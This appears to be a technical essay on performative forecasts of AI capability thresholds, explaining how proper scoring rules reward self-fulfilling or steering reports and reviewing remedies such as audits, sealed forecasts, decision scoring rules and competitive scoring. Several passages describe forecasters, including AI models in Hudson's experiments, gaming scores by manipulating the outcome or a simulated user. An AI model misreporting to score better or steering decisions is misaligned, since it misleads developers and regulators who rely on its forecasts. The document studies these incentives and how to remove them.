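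They would also need cases in which the forecast changed but the evidence about the models did not. Mistakes can provide these cases. In the 2025 survey, for example, respondents were given an outdated hacking score. Suppose a company acts on a published forecast about its rivals that contains a similar error, then reverses its decision when the error is corrected. The rivals' true abilities can't explain the reversal, so the forecast probably does. This would work less well for forecasts about a company's own models, since its staff already know how those models scored.

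An experiment would give clearer answers. Evaluators working inside a company could give its teams forecasts on randomly chosen dates and record when each team began work on safeguards. They could vary the timing of routine forecasts by a few weeks, but they couldn't ethically withhold an urgent warning.

A simpler record would help verify a delay like Anthropic's. The company could file its training schedule with an outside evaluator every quarter, along with the reasons for any later change. If the October schedule had pretraining starting in November, an outsider could confirm that the company had postponed it. The reasons would still be the company's own account, but written before it knew how the public would react.

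Threshold crossings alone would give researchers far too few cases to tell whether forecasts change what developers do. Suppose half of developers have their safeguards ready on time without a forecast, and a good forecast raises that to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large effect with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 39 independent crossings with a forecast and 39 without. Twelve companies with a handful of thresholds each would take many years to produce that many crossings. Companies move staff, allocate computing power and schedule tests every week, so researchers could study those decisions much sooner.

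## Why do scoring rules fail when the forecast changes the outcome?

Proper scoring rules make honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecaster can't affect the event. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the report and q is the true probability of a crossing. Normally the forecaster controls only p, so reporting q minimizes the expected score.

If people react to the forecast, q depends on p. Let f(p) be the true probability of a crossing by the stated date after someone has published p. The expected score becomes

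(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The score combines a penalty for being wrong with a penalty for how hard the event is to predict. When the forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster affects both. A somewhat wrong forecast can then score better than an accurate one if it pushes the true probability towards 0 or 1, where the outcome is easier to predict.

### When a published forecast can be accurate

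If publishing a forecast p leads to the outcome f(p), the forecast is accurate only when f(p) = p, which is called a fixed point. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes two 1954 papers on this problem. Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could correctly announce an election result when voters react to the announcement. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked the same about a market price. Both papers showed that an accurate forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

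For a yes-or-no question, a graph shows why a fixed point exists when the true probability f(p) varies continuously with the published probability p. With p on the horizontal axis and f(p) on the vertical axis, the two are equal along the diagonal. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. A curve with a jump can skip over the diagonal without touching it.

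Even if a fixed point exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In the earlier example of a company that slows down when it reads a high forecast, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p and the fixed point is about 53 per cent. If the company gives the forecast only half as much weight, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.25p and the fixed point is 64 per cent. A forecaster who misjudges their own credibility will therefore publish the wrong number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

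### How a false report can earn a better score

Suppose a forecast is partly self-fulfilling, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

| Report | True probability afterwards | Cost of being wrong | Cost of unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
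| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who reports 60 per cent is exactly right and expects a score of 0.24. Reporting 100 per cent instead raises the chance of a crossing from 60 to 80 per cent, so the forecast is wrong by 20 points. The expected score still improves to 0.20, so the false report benefits the forecaster but nobody else.

### When a developer acts at a cut-off

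If a developer changes its training plans once the forecast reaches a cut-off, f jumps at that cut-off. This happens with a safety threshold when the developer commits to postponing training once a crossing looks likely enough.

Suppose a developer will postpone training if the published probability of a crossing by the stated date is at least 50 per cent, and go ahead otherwise. The chance of a crossing is 20 per cent if it postpones and 80 per cent if it goes ahead. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high and any lower forecast is too low, so there is no fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the probability it produces.

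The best report is 50 per cent, with an expected score of 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.25. A report just below 50 per cent scores almost the same. Either way, the forecast differs from the true probability by about 30 points. A forecaster who knows how the developer will behave can score no better than one who knows nothing and says 50 per cent every time. The score also gives the forecaster practically no reason to choose 50 per cent over 49.9, even though that choice decides whether the developer postpones training.

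With a cut-off θ other than 50 per cent, the forecaster does have a preference. If neither action makes the forecast come true, the best report is still at the cut-off or just below it, and the expected score there is

θ² + f × (1 − 2θ)

where f is 0.2 if the developer postpones training and 0.8 if it goes ahead. When θ is below one half, the forecaster scores better if f is small, and so reports just enough to trigger the delay. When θ is above one half, the forecaster scores better if the developer goes ahead. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, a report of 60 scores 0.32 and a report just below it scores 0.20, so a forecaster who cares only about the score would keep quiet about an 80 per cent chance of a crossing. The low cut-offs that suit developers with a lot to lose therefore also give the forecaster the safer incentive.

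Some cut-offs leave a fixed point. If the probability of a crossing is still at least θ with the delay, the forecaster can publish that probability and be right. The same is true if the probability is below θ without the delay. An accurate forecast is impossible only when the delay lowers the probability from θ or higher to below θ, which is often what the developer hopes for.

The announced delays are too short to cause a problem as large as the one in the example. In the earlier calculation, a six-week delay lowered the chance of a crossing within 9 months from 21 to 16 per cent. If the developer would delay only when the forecast is at least 20 per cent, no accurate forecast exists, but the best report is 20 per cent, which is wrong by only 4 percentage points. If the cut-off is 10 per cent, a forecast of 16 per cent is accurate. If the developer only starts work on safeguards at its cut-off,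 f stays nearly flat and the ordinary scoring rules still work.

Forecasters can also get around a jump by randomizing. In the 50 per cent example, a forecaster could toss a coin between 50 per cent and a report just below it. The average report and the average outcome would then both be about 50 per cent. Perdomo proves that forecasts which are right on average in this sense always exist, even if f jumps, and that an algorithm can learn them from repeated trials. But each forecast would still be wrong by 30 points, and the coin toss would determine whether the developer postponed training. Learning also takes many trials, because the error falls only with the square root of their number, but crossings are rare.

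### How wrong the best report can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how far a forecaster who wants the best expected score will depart from the truth. The forecaster, who can be a person or an AI system, knows how people will react to each possible report, but the organizer who chooses the scoring rule doesn't.

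For the Brier score, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. The expected score simplifies to f(p)(1 − 2p) + p². At the best report, unless that report is 0 or 1, its slope is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

Here f′(p) is how many points the true probability moves when the report moves by one point. The error is zero only if small changes in the report don't affect the outcome, or if the best report is 50 per cent.

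Other proper scores have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there is a reaction under which a different report scores better. Such a reaction exists even among those that have no other fixed point and in which a change in the report always changes the true probability by a smaller amount. These reactions aren't rare, because if the reaction is a random smooth curve, the probability that the best report between 0 and 1 is a fixed point is zero under fairly mild conditions.

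They also limit the size of the error. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is at most L/2 under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. The best report can be further from the fixed point, by up to L / (2(1 − L)) for the Brier score when L is below 1. With L = 0.2, the best report under the Brier score can be up to 10 percentage points from the truth and 12.5 from the fixed point.

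Errors of this size matter most when the true probability is low. In the next table, the fixed point is always 10 per cent, and the true probability rises with the reported probability at the stated slope.

| Slope of the reaction | Best report (Brier) | True probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 5% |

With a slope of only 0.1, the report is about half the true probability. A developer with a cut-off of 8 per cent would do nothing, even though the true probability is higher than that. The logarithmic score brings the report closer to the true probability because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Even at a slope of 0.2, the best-scoring report is about 6 per cent when the true probability is about 9 per cent.

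If forecasts make a crossing less likely, the error goes the other way. With f(p) = 0.3 − 0.5p, the fixed point is 20 per cent, but the report with the best expected score is 27.5 per cent, which makes the true probability about 16 per cent. The forecaster exaggerates the danger because a higher forecast leads the developer to make a crossing rarer, and so easier to predict. This error is safer, at least until developers learn to discount the forecasts.

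Oesterheld and colleagues checked the size of these errors in simulations. For yes-or-no questions, they tried reactions with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to one half, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For forecasts with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reactions, and their program solved 948 of them in the time allowed. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true distributions, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. A forecaster who put one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low would make an error of about 0.10.

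These averages come from randomly generated reactions. Nobody has measured the slope for a real developer. The small effect of the announced delays suggests the slope may often be low.

Forecasters can manipulate outcomes without meaning to. It is reasonable to doubt that they would do so deliberately for a better Brier score, since the gain in the self-fulfilling example was 0.04 and most forecasters care more about their reputation or about avoiding disaster. But an organizer who keeps only the forecasters with the best scores will tend to keep those whose errors happen to make outcomes more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same risk in AI training, where developers may try many training methods and keep the one with the best accumulated score. In the 50 per cent cut-off example, a forecaster who ignored the reaction and honestly reported 80 per cent would score 0.52,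 and might well lose the job to one who had learned to report 50 per cent.

### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no questions, organizers can design a score that keeps the best report close to a fixed point. Let G(p) be the reward that a forecaster expects for honestly reporting a belief of p when the report has no influence, and let g be its slope. The error formula for any smooth proper score is then

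p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

To keep the error small, the organizer needs a slope g that changes quickly relative to its size, such as the exponential g(p) = e^(Kp). The ratio g/g′ is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. If L is at most 0.5, K = 50 keeps the error within one percentage point.

The problem is that the incentive to report accurately becomes extremely uneven. With K = 50, a given small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that every score with such a tight limit on the error has the same problem.

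The defect is less serious for a developer with a low cut-off. The mirror image of the exponential score, with g(p) = −e^(−Kp), has the same limit on the error but puts the high stakes at low probabilities. With K = 50, about 92 per cent of its weight falls on cut-offs below 5 per cent. For the reaction in the table with a slope of 0.2, the best report would be 9.5 per cent, and the true probability would then be 9.9 per cent. But the forecaster has almost no reason to distinguish between 40 and 90 per cent. No choice of K helps if f jumps, because the guarantee requires a limit on its slope.

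The method also stops working when a question has more than two outcomes, such as a crossing this year, next year or later. All possible forecasts can be drawn as points on a map, where height is the expected reward for an honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any proper score, the map has a stretch of contour line that bends only gently. A forecaster who misreports by moving along this stretch loses little expected reward. If the true probabilities shift uphill whenever the report moves that way, the forecaster gains by misreporting. With only two outcomes, all forecasts lie on a single line, so the forecaster cannot move sideways. With three or more, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, even if the organizer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence.

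This problem affects forecasts that give a full distribution of crossing dates, because there are many possible outcomes. Take the earlier example, in which the crossing is equally likely at any time over 24 months and an honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 4 months. Suppose that if a forecaster announces month 12 as a certainty, there is an even chance that the developer adopts it as a target and meets it exactly. Otherwise, the crossing date is as uncertain as before. The announcement has a CRPS of 0 if the developer meets the target and an expected CRPS of 6 months otherwise. Its overall expected CRPS is therefore 3 months, which is better than the honest forecast's 4.

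Splitting the distribution into yes-or-no questions about successive dates doesn't restore the guarantee if one forecaster answers them all. The sum of the scores on those questions is a proper score for the whole distribution, so the forecaster can misreport on one date to gain on another. Different forecasters could each answer one question, but their answers might contradict each other.

A sensible compromise is to match the forecast's format to the decision it informs. A developer can use a full distribution over crossing dates to plan its safeguards, because starting that work early hardly changes the date. A forecast used to decide whether to postpone a training run can change the date a lot, so a single yes-or-no question with a specially designed score is safer.

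### Audits and repeated updates

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar negative result and proposes a different remedy. In his "drift" model, the true probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. The self-fulfilling example fits this model, with an original probability of 60 per cent that moves halfway to the forecast. In his "reversion" model, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50 per cent, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. Under both models, no strictly proper score makes it best to report the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

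Chan then adds an audit, in which the expected fine grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. If the forecaster in the self-fulfilling example still earns the Brier score and also expects a fine of (k/2)(p − 0.6)², the best report is

p = 0.6 + 0.1/k

With k = 1 the forecaster reports 70 per cent, and with k = 20 about 60.5. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. If the organizer pays a flat fee instead of a score, the incentive disappears, because the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable outcome and only wants to avoid the fine.

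An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal documents could perform such an audit by comparing the published forecast with what staff told each other. But the auditor needs an independent estimate of the honest probability, which is hard to get when several numbers look equally plausible. A flat fee also gives nobody a reason to improve their forecasts, and Chan acknowledges it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. His definition of honesty is also debatable. In the reversion model, a forecaster who honestly reports an original probability of 90 per cent lowers the true probability to about 64 per cent, so the forecast the audit requires is inaccurate.

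Another approach is to stop the forecaster from trying to optimize the reaction to its forecast. In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues defined a forecast p* as "performatively stable" if no other report would have scored better against f(p*), the true probability after people react to p*. Under a strictly proper score, the best report against f(p*) is f(p*) itself, so a stable forecast is always a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend this standard because it leaves accuracy as the only incentive.

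A forecaster can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly publishing, watching how people react and updating. In the self-fulfilling example, starting from zero, the forecasts run 0, 30, 45, 52.5 and 56.3 per cent, and approach 60. With f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, they alternate above and below the fixed point and settle at about 53 per cent. The forecasts converge from any starting point if the absolute value of the slope is always less than 1. But with the 50 per cent cut-off, they alternate between 20 and 80 per cent forever, and the developer changes its plans with every update.

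The procedure assumes that the forecaster can observe the new probability after each update, but forecasters see only one outcome, at the end. Until then, they have to infer the reaction from announcements, hiring or changes in the training schedule. AI forecasters fit the approach better. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that ordinary training adjusts a model to match outcomes while treating them as unaffected by its forecasts, so under suitable conditions it leads to fixed points. A training method that tries different forecasts and reinforces whichever score best leads the model to manipulate the outcome again.

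### Preventing the forecast from having any influence

If nobody sees a forecast until the date has passed, it can't change the outcome, and ordinary proper scores work again. A forecaster could give a sealed prediction to a third party, who would open and score it later. This is a good way to identify skilled forecasters, but the developer can't use a sealed forecast to prepare for a crossing.

A lottery would keep some of the benefit. After the forecaster submits a probability, a random draw decides whether to publish it, and organizers score only the unpublished forecasts. The forecaster's best report is then the probability of a crossing if nobody sees the forecast. In the 50 per cent cut-off example, that is 80 per cent, assuming the developer goes ahead when it has no forecast. If the forecast is published, the developer sees the 80 per cent warning and postpones training. The forecast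 then looks badly wrong, but nobody scores it.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier research on AI forecasters took this general approach and had the AI predict a world it couldn't influence. The approach yields less evidence and sometimes withholds warnings. If the draw seals one forecast in ten, twenty thresholds provide only two scores. Sealing more would build a record faster but would leave developers uninformed more often, which is hard to justify when the danger is urgent.

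Sealing forecasts also doesn't stop forecasters from affecting the outcome directly. A company that has submitted a sealed forecast of when it will cross a threshold still controls its training schedule, and could change that schedule to make the forecast come true. Hiding the estimates that companies make under the EU Code would therefore not make them safe to score.

Organizers could instead score people only on minor questions, such as next month's benchmark results, and leave the important forecasts unscored. Forecasters would then have no reason to manipulate whether a model crosses a threshold, but skill at predicting benchmark results may not carry over to predicting crossings.

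Diluting each person's influence looks more promising. Suppose 20 people forecast the same crossing, organizers publish only the average, and each person earns a Brier score on their own report. If one person changes their report, the average moves by only a twentieth as much. In the self-fulfilling example, everyone's best report falls from 100 to about 60.5 per cent, close to the true probability of about 60.3 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that prices in prediction markets similarly end up close to a fixed point if every trader is small. The protection weakens if forecasters coordinate, and 20 people who rely on the same AI model may end up acting like one forecaster with 20 times the influence.

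### Whether a developer should want a fixed point

Accuracy alone doesn't settle which forecast to publish, because several forecasts may be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, so the forecast affects the chance of a run. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points, meaning that each would be perfectly accurate if published. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so an AI judged on that score has no reason to prefer the 10 per cent forecast, which would probably save the bank.

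A forecaster may prefer the worse outcome when a forecast can start a race between AI companies. Suppose a forecast below 50 per cent prevents a race and leaves a 20 per cent chance of a crossing within a year, while a higher one starts a race and raises the chance to 95 per cent. Both 20 and 95 per cent are fixed points. Their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and about 0.05, and lower is better, so the forecaster gets the best score by starting the race. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper score, a fixed point between two others is never the best of the three.

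The organizer can choose whether the forecaster prefers the fixed point with the highest probability or the one with the lowest. The exponential score rewards the highest, and its mirror image rewards the lowest, which is 20 per cent in the race example. But the lowest chance of a crossing isn't always the least harmful outcome. A reassuring forecast might also lead a developer to stop work on its safeguards, and the added harm from a crossing without them can outweigh its lower probability.

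A fixed point can also be the least informative forecast available. Perdomo constructs a case in which the true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50 per cent than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50 per cent leads to 51. No single forecast is accurate, but one that varies randomly between 50 per cent and slightly above it is right on average. Its expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0 or 100 per cent scores 0.01, because it makes the event almost certain not to happen or almost certain to happen. Perdomo concludes that a good forecast has to steer events as well as match them. This is uncomfortable for a safety threshold, because it gives the forecaster a decision that should belong to the developer and its regulators.

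In the 50 per cent cut-off example, the developer needs two forecasts rather than one. The chance of a crossing is 80 per cent if it goes ahead with training and 20 per cent if it postpones. Publishing both figures may change what the developer does, but it needn't make either wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends scoring rules to forecasts of this kind.

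## Can forecasts conditional on the developer's decision solve the problem?

In a conditional forecast, the forecaster states a separate risk of harm for each action the developer might take, such as training its next model now or delaying for six months. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures under several pollution scenarios and leave governments to choose among them. Ideally, the forecast affects only which action the developer takes, not the consequences of that action.

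### When an accurate conditional forecast exists

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the exact condition. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. The forecast doesn't disturb what it predicts if

P(Y | A, F) = P(Y | A)

In words, the chance of harm given any particular action would be the same whatever forecast was published. They prove that if a forecaster knows only which things can influence which, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the forecast can influence the outcome solely through the action.

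A forecast could also change the risk it predicts in other ways. Suppose delay leaves a 40 per cent risk with the current safeguards team and 25 per cent with a team twice the size, and managers will double the team if the published risk of delay is 30 per cent or more. A forecast of 40 per cent then lowers the risk to 25 per cent, and a forecast of 25 per cent leaves it at 40 per cent. No forecast for "delay" is accurate, because the word covers two different plans. Forecasters can solve this by treating "delay with the current team" and "delay with a doubled team" as separate actions. Rivals who read the forecast and change their own plans are harder to deal with, because the developer doesn't choose their actions.

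### How a forecaster can steer the decision

Even if the condition holds, ordinary scores can reward a false forecast. Suppose the true risk of harm is 95 per cent if the developer trains now and 40 per cent if it delays, and the developer takes whichever action has the lower reported risk. Organizers can score only the forecast for that action, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

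| Reported risk of training now | Reported risk of delay | What the developer does | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | Delays | 40% | 0.24 |
| 95% | 100% | Trains now | 95% | 0.0475 |

An honest forecaster gets the developer to delay and expects a score of 0.24. A forecaster who falsely reports that delay is certain to cause harm gets the developer to train and expects a score of 0.0475, which is about five times better. The logarithmic score creates the same incentive, with an expected score of 0.67 for the honest forecaster and 0.20 for the dishonest one. The dishonest forecaster will also have an excellent record, because harm follows 95 per cent of the time when they forecast 95 per cent, and nobody tests the false forecast about delay.

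When a developer is choosing between two actions, a forecaster can improve their expected Brier score by steering it towards the riskier one only if the two risks add up to more than 100 per cent. A forecaster who sees a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe from training and a 1 per cent risk from delay has no such motive, because the safer action is also more predictable. The problem is more likely to affect questions about threshold crossings, because a crossing can be nearly certain if training goes ahead.

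Low risks can create the opposite incentive. Suppose the developer delays only if that lowers the reported risk by at least 3 percentage points, and the true risks are 5 per cent for training and 3 per cent for delay. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, the developer trains and the forecaster's expected score is 0.0475. Exaggerating the risk of training to 7 per cent makes the developer delay, which improves the expected score to 0.029. The developer would have chosen to train if it had known the true risks.

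A forecaster may even gain by misreporting the risk of the action the developer takes. If the developer trains whenever the reported risk of training is below 90 per cent, a forecaster in the original example can report 89 per cent instead of 95. The developer then trains, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.051, still far better than 0.24. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically no ordinary score prevents this for every rule a developer might use to turn forecasts into actions. Either organizers have to change what they score, or the developer has to change how it decides.

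### Giving the forecaster a stake in the outcome

In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm studied decision rules, which turn forecasts into actions. The obvious rule is to take whichever action looks best. They proved that no symmetric score for a single forecaster can guarantee that this rule picks the best action, as Hudson (2024) recounts in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "harm" and "no harm" wouldn't change it. But Othman and Sandholm also found scores that work when one outcome is good and the other bad, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

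One such score is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 whenever harm occurs. If the true risk is q, an honest forecaster expects

q(1 − q) + q = q(2 − q)

The expected penalty rises with q over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecaster always prefers that the developer take the safer action. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.64 for honesty and 0.9975 for steering.

The developer can create the same incentive by selling shares. Suppose it offers the forecaster 200 shares, each of which pays $1 if no harm occurs, at prices spread evenly from $0 to $1. If the developer is going to delay, each share is worth 60 cents, so the forecaster buys the 120 shares priced below that. They cost $36 in total and return $72 on average, for an expected profit of $36. If the developer is going to train, each share is worth 5 cents, so the forecaster buys only 10 and expects a profit of 25 cents.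 The forecaster therefore recommends delay, and buying 120 of the 200 shares shows that they put the risk of harm at 40 per cent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* proves that, apart from some edge cases, every score that elicits both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast is equivalent to selling shares in the developer's success. Such a score can give the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest only about the expected value of the recommended action. The developer can work out the probability of harm from that value if the question is yes-or-no, but can't work out a whole distribution of crossing dates. Any extra reward for getting the distribution right would tempt the forecaster to recommend an action with predictable dates. A developer that needs the distribution could ask for it after committing to an action.

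Delay also has a cost, which the forecaster's penalty has to include. Let y be 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, p the reported risk of the chosen action, c the cost of that action as a fraction of the harm, and w the weight on accuracy:

Penalty = y + c + w(p − y)²

Boeken and colleagues prove that a score of this kind works if w is smaller than the difference in expected loss between the actions. The developer would have to know a lower limit on that difference beforehand, but the difference is much of what it wants to learn from the forecast. Still, a small w keeps the loss from a mistake small. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score never exceeds 0.25, so the forecaster can gain by steering the decision only if the actions' expected losses differ by less than w/4. With w = 0.1, the developer loses at most the equivalent of a 2.5-percentage-point increase in risk.

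The more serious difficulty is deciding whose losses to count. If the developer sets c and counts lost revenue in full but harm to the public only in part, the forecaster's best recommendation will also give too little weight to public harm. Hudson objects that people often can't say what they value with enough precision for this approach, and that some outcomes might change what the decision-maker wants or can honestly report. A regulator could set c for a narrow question about one threshold, but assigning a value to every consequence of training a powerful model would be much harder.

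Forecasters may also have a personal stake in the decision. Suppose an employee would lose $200,000 in share value if the developer delayed. A $1,000 prize for accuracy would hardly persuade that employee to report a risk that leads to a delay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes scores for people with such a stake. As Chen and colleagues explain, the method compensates forecasters when the decision goes against them, so that they no longer mind which action the decision-maker takes. Here, the developer would owe the employee $200,000 whenever it delayed. Boutilier also assumes that the action doesn't affect the event being forecast, which is rarely true of a decision about training. It is simpler to use forecasters who own no shares in the company.

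### Leaving the decision partly to chance

A developer can keep an ordinary proper score if it sometimes takes the action that looks worse. Chen and colleagues show that every action must have some chance of being taken, and that organizers should divide the score by that chance:

Score = Brier score of the chosen action ÷ probability of choosing it

Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the developer takes the less attractive action. On average, the forecaster's score is then the sum of the Brier scores for all the actions, whichever the developer prefers. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect a question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked are worth more.

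Suppose the developer takes the action with the lower reported risk nine times in ten and the other action one time in ten. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 for the delay forecast and 0.0475 for the other, or 0.2875 in total. A forecaster who reports a 100 per cent risk for delay expects 0.60 for that forecast and 0.6475 in total, so steering the decision no longer reduces the expected penalty.

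However, the developer must sometimes train when it believes training is much more dangerous. A one-in-ten chance of training raises the average risk from 40 to 45.5 per cent. Reducing the chance to one in a hundred limits the increase to about half a percentage point, but organizers then have to multiply some scores by 100. A forecaster who correctly put the risk of training at 95 per cent would get a penalty of 90 if the lottery led to training and no harm followed.

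The public is unlikely to accept a lottery that might lead to a catastrophe, and forecasters may doubt that the developer would obey the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this commitment may not be credible. Lotteries make more sense when every option is acceptable, such as when deciding whether to wait two or four weeks before using a new model for research.

Boeken and colleagues propose another way to remove the reward for predictability. Organizers would score only the gap between the forecast and how often harm actually occurs after an action. For an action that the developer takes n times, let h be the share of cases that end in harm. The estimated penalty for a forecast of p is

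(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck, since h will differ from the true risk by chance when there are few cases. If two of five delays end in harm, a forecast of 40 per cent scores −0.06 and one of 100 per cent scores 0.30. An honest forecaster averages zero whichever action the developer takes, so forecasters gain no advantage from an easier question.

But this score only makes the forecaster indifferent between honest reports and some false ones. Someone who is accurate about training but falsely reports that delay is certain to cause harm also averages zero. The method also needs at least two comparable cases of every action the developer takes, because with one case the formula divides by zero. It therefore suits routine model updates better than first crossings of a threshold.

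### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to score forecasters against each other. With two forecasters, each one's reward is the other's Brier score minus their own, both calculated for the chosen action. If that action is easy to predict, both get a better Brier score and the advantage cancels out.

Suppose both forecasters honestly report 95 per cent for training and 40 per cent for delay. The developer delays, and each forecaster expects a reward of zero. If one instead reports 100 per cent for delay, the average report for delay rises to 70 per cent, still below the 95 per cent for training. The developer delays anyway, and the liar expects to lose 0.36. If both tell this lie, the developer trains and both expect zero again. Either could then gain 0.36 by telling the truth, so the shared lie is unstable.

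Hudson proves that this works for any number of forecasters if the developer uses an "optimistic" rule, which judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. Averaging the forecasts is enough with two forecasters, but with more, some of them may have to cooperate, or the developer must occasionally leave one out at random. Hudson also proves that if a symmetric score makes honesty optimal in this sense, it must be zero-sum, so one forecaster gains only what others lose. The developer can compare many detailed plans this way by repeatedly halving the list, which would take ten rounds for about a thousand plans.

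The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters don't, so the optimistic rule makes the developer too confident. If two forecasters independently estimate a 40 per cent risk, and each is equally likely to say 30 or 50 per cent, the lower estimate averages 35 per cent. With ten such forecasters, the lowest estimate is almost always 30 per cent.

Using the average reduces that bias, but a better-informed forecaster may still have a reason to steer the decision. Suppose both forecasters know that the risk of delay is 40 per cent. One thinks the risk of training is 60 per cent, and the other knows it is 95. If both are honest, the developer delays and neither gains. The better-informed forecaster could instead report 100 per cent for delay and 79 per cent for training. The averages become 70 per cent for delay and 69.5 for training, so the developer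 trains. That forecaster is off by 16 points on training and the rival by 35, for an expected gain of about 0.10. Competition removes the incentive to steer the developer towards a predictable action, but it can create an incentive to steer it towards one that the rival understands badly.

Hudson tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The models predicted what would follow each action, and a simulated user usually took the actions whose predicted outcomes looked best. During training, the models could improve their scores by influencing the user. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Models that competed became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving.

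In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training in which the predictions had no influence. This shows the method can work when the competitors know nearly the same things. Two companies' forecasting teams would be a much harder case because each would have its own secret test results. Hudson names differing information and more realistic environments as the main subjects for further work.

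### When a delay is itself a warning sign

All these remedies concern the forecaster's incentives. Even an honest forecast can mislead a developer if its decision depends on something that also affects the risk, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose a developer tests every model before deciding whether to delay, and half the models have alarming results. Suppose also that delay halves the risk whether or not the results are alarming.

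| Test result | Risk if the developer trains now | Risk if it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 30% |
| Reassuring | 10% | 5% |

A developer might delay training only after alarming results, with harm following 30 per cent of its delays and 10 per cent of its decisions to train. An outsider who doesn't know the results would be right to forecast a 30 per cent risk if the developer delays and a 10 per cent risk if it trains. If the developer mistook these forecasts for the effects of its actions, it would conclude that delay triples the risk. If it then always trained immediately, its average risk would rise from 20 to 35 per cent, whereas always delaying would have lowered it to 17.5 per cent.

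The outsider's figures are still useful. A government that hears about a delay should use the 30 per cent to judge how worried to be. The developer needs to know what would happen if it delayed this particular model, so its forecast has to take account of the test result, just as the biosecurity experts' estimates depended on which tests AI had passed. In their analysis of decisions, Boeken and colleagues assume that no shared cause confounds the action and the outcome, but they extend their results to cases in which forecasters can observe such a cause.

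The economist Robin Hanson encountered this problem with decision markets, which he proposed in 1999. In a decision market, people bet on what will happen if someone takes a particular action. A contract might pay $1 if the developer delays and harm follows, and refund the buyer if the developer doesn't delay. If the contract costs 30 cents, traders collectively put the risk of harm given a delay at about 30 per cent. The decision-maker compares this with the price of a similar contract for training.

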